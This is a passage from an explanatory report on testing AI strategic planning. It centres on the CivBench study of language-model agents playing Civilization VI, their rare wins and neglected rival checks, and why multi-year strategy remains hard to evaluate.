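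Some military AI is already used in combat. In May 2026, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of the Air Force's special operations command, said an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in Operation Epic Fury (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). This is a commander's assessment rather than a controlled comparison, and it doesn't show that the tool can plan a campaign. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports another official's prediction that AI will transform military war games in the coming years.

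### Running a civilization

Governments have many goals at once, and their decisions can take decades to show results. Language models can already recall a lot about how governments work. *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026), an essay by a developer of AI for governments, reports that GPT-5 correctly answered 99.26% of 3,497 multiple-choice questions about British law, parliamentary procedure and official guidance. The developer concluded that the quiz had measured recall, so he used the strategy game Civilization VI to test whether a model could apply its knowledge.

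In Civilization VI, several players each build a civilization over hundreds of turns. They start cities, trade, do research, make alliances and fight. They can win in six ways, including military conquest, scientific progress and the spread of culture or religion. Early choices limit later ones, and much of the map is hidden.

In *CivBench*, Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) analyzed 23 full games in which an AI agent played against built-in opponents. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and, in one game, Kimi K2.5. They won three and lost 20. All three wins were science victories, and all came in the 19 games played at a medium difficulty, which gives the built-in opponents no special advantages.

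Only one of several civilizations can win each game, so three wins in 19 is not as poor a result as it would be in a two-player game. No people or simple programs played through the same text interface, so there is no baseline. There were also too few games to rank the models.

CivBench's logs are more informative than its scores. An agent has 76 tools for inspecting or controlling parts of the game, and it sees only what it requests through them. Agents had written guidance to check every 20 turns how close each rival was to winning, but they checked only once every 30 to 75 turns. In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed the winning threat at least 20 turns before the end, but in eight of them the agent never checked during those last 20 turns.

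By the middle of one game the essay describes, an agent had a dominant trade network, alliances on every border and a diplomatic victory within reach. But French culture had been spreading into every city on the map for about a hundred turns, and by the time the agent recognized the threat, it had no peaceful way to stop it. On turn 305, it destroyed the city of Toulouse with two nuclear devices, but France still won. In another game, the agent built a strong scientific lead while France spread Catholicism for 76 turns, even though the agent had tools for tracking religion and instructions to use them.

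A person would have been more likely to notice, because the map, notifications and other signals stay on the screen without anyone asking for them. The defeats were therefore partly a result of the interface. A program could send the agent a report on every rival every 20 turns, but Andrews and colleagues haven't tested whether this would help the agent win more games. They also don't claim that an earlier check would have prevented any particular defeat.

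The remedy would be harder to copy in a real government. Unlike a programmer listing Civilization's six kinds of victory, a finance ministry can't list every way a rival state, a new technology or a clever group of taxpayers might upset its plans. Somebody has to decide what to watch before it looks important, just as the forklift maker would have had to watch for long-term contracts.

The agents also failed to carry out many of their own plans. Each turn, they wrote down what they intended to do over the next five to ten turns, such as founding a second city. The team followed 142 of these commitments and gave half credit for those partly carried out. The score was 57.7% after ten turns and 63.4% after 20. At that point, the agents had not even partly carried out 27.5% of these commitments. Some of these may have been sensible changes of plan, which the score doesn't separate from lapses.

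CivBench tests planning and monitoring over a long game, but not the full planner in the forecast. The agents could divide their work as they liked and get an estimate of the damage from a single attack, but they had no tool for simulating the rest of the game after each of two possible decisions and comparing the results. Adding one might prevent some defeats, although several models got worse at simpler tasks when Qian and colleagues gave them a perfect simulator.

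### Why is multi-year strategy still untested?

Each test leaves out something that the forecast needs, as the table shows.

| Test | Length of the task | Opponents | Human comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kenyan businesses | About six months | Ordinary local competitors | Similar owners without the adviser |
| Start-up strategies | A written proposal | None | Entrepreneurs and investors |
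| Vending contest | One simulated year | Two other AI models | None |
| Real shop and café | Months so far | Ordinary local competitors | None |
| Third DASH experiment | Problems to solve within an hour | A written scenario | Military crews outside their usual field |
| CivBench | Hundreds of turns | Programs built into the game | None |

A real five-year test that started with a model from 2026 would end in 2031, when nobody would still be choosing that model. The Kenyan trial has this problem after only a few years. Telling a 60% success rate from a 50% one would also take about 190 market entries, which would cost about $38 billion at $200 million each.

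Companies and ministries that already use AI for planning can't easily measure its effect from their own results. A ministry can't compare its year with that of an identical ministry without the software. A firm that buys an AI planner may also hire better managers or have more money than its competitors, and any of these could explain higher profits. Random assignment solved this problem in Kenya because there were hundreds of small, similar businesses. Each country has only one finance ministry, and few firms would let chance decide whether a person or an AI plans their next factory.

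Simulated time is much cheaper. A CivBench game takes two to eight hours and costs between $31 and $229 in model fees. But the opponents follow programmed rules and don't adapt to the agent between games. CivBench can also connect only one agent to the game at a time, which makes contests between agents difficult. Rivals do respond to the agent in the vending contest and the crisis games with AI leaders, but they are other models and may share its habits and blind spots.

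A team of excellent human players would be a better opponent, but a long game would take them many hours. Even a clear win over that team would not show that an AI planner can handle real-world tasks, because Civilization's rules stay the same for all 300 turns and its designers created every threat in it.
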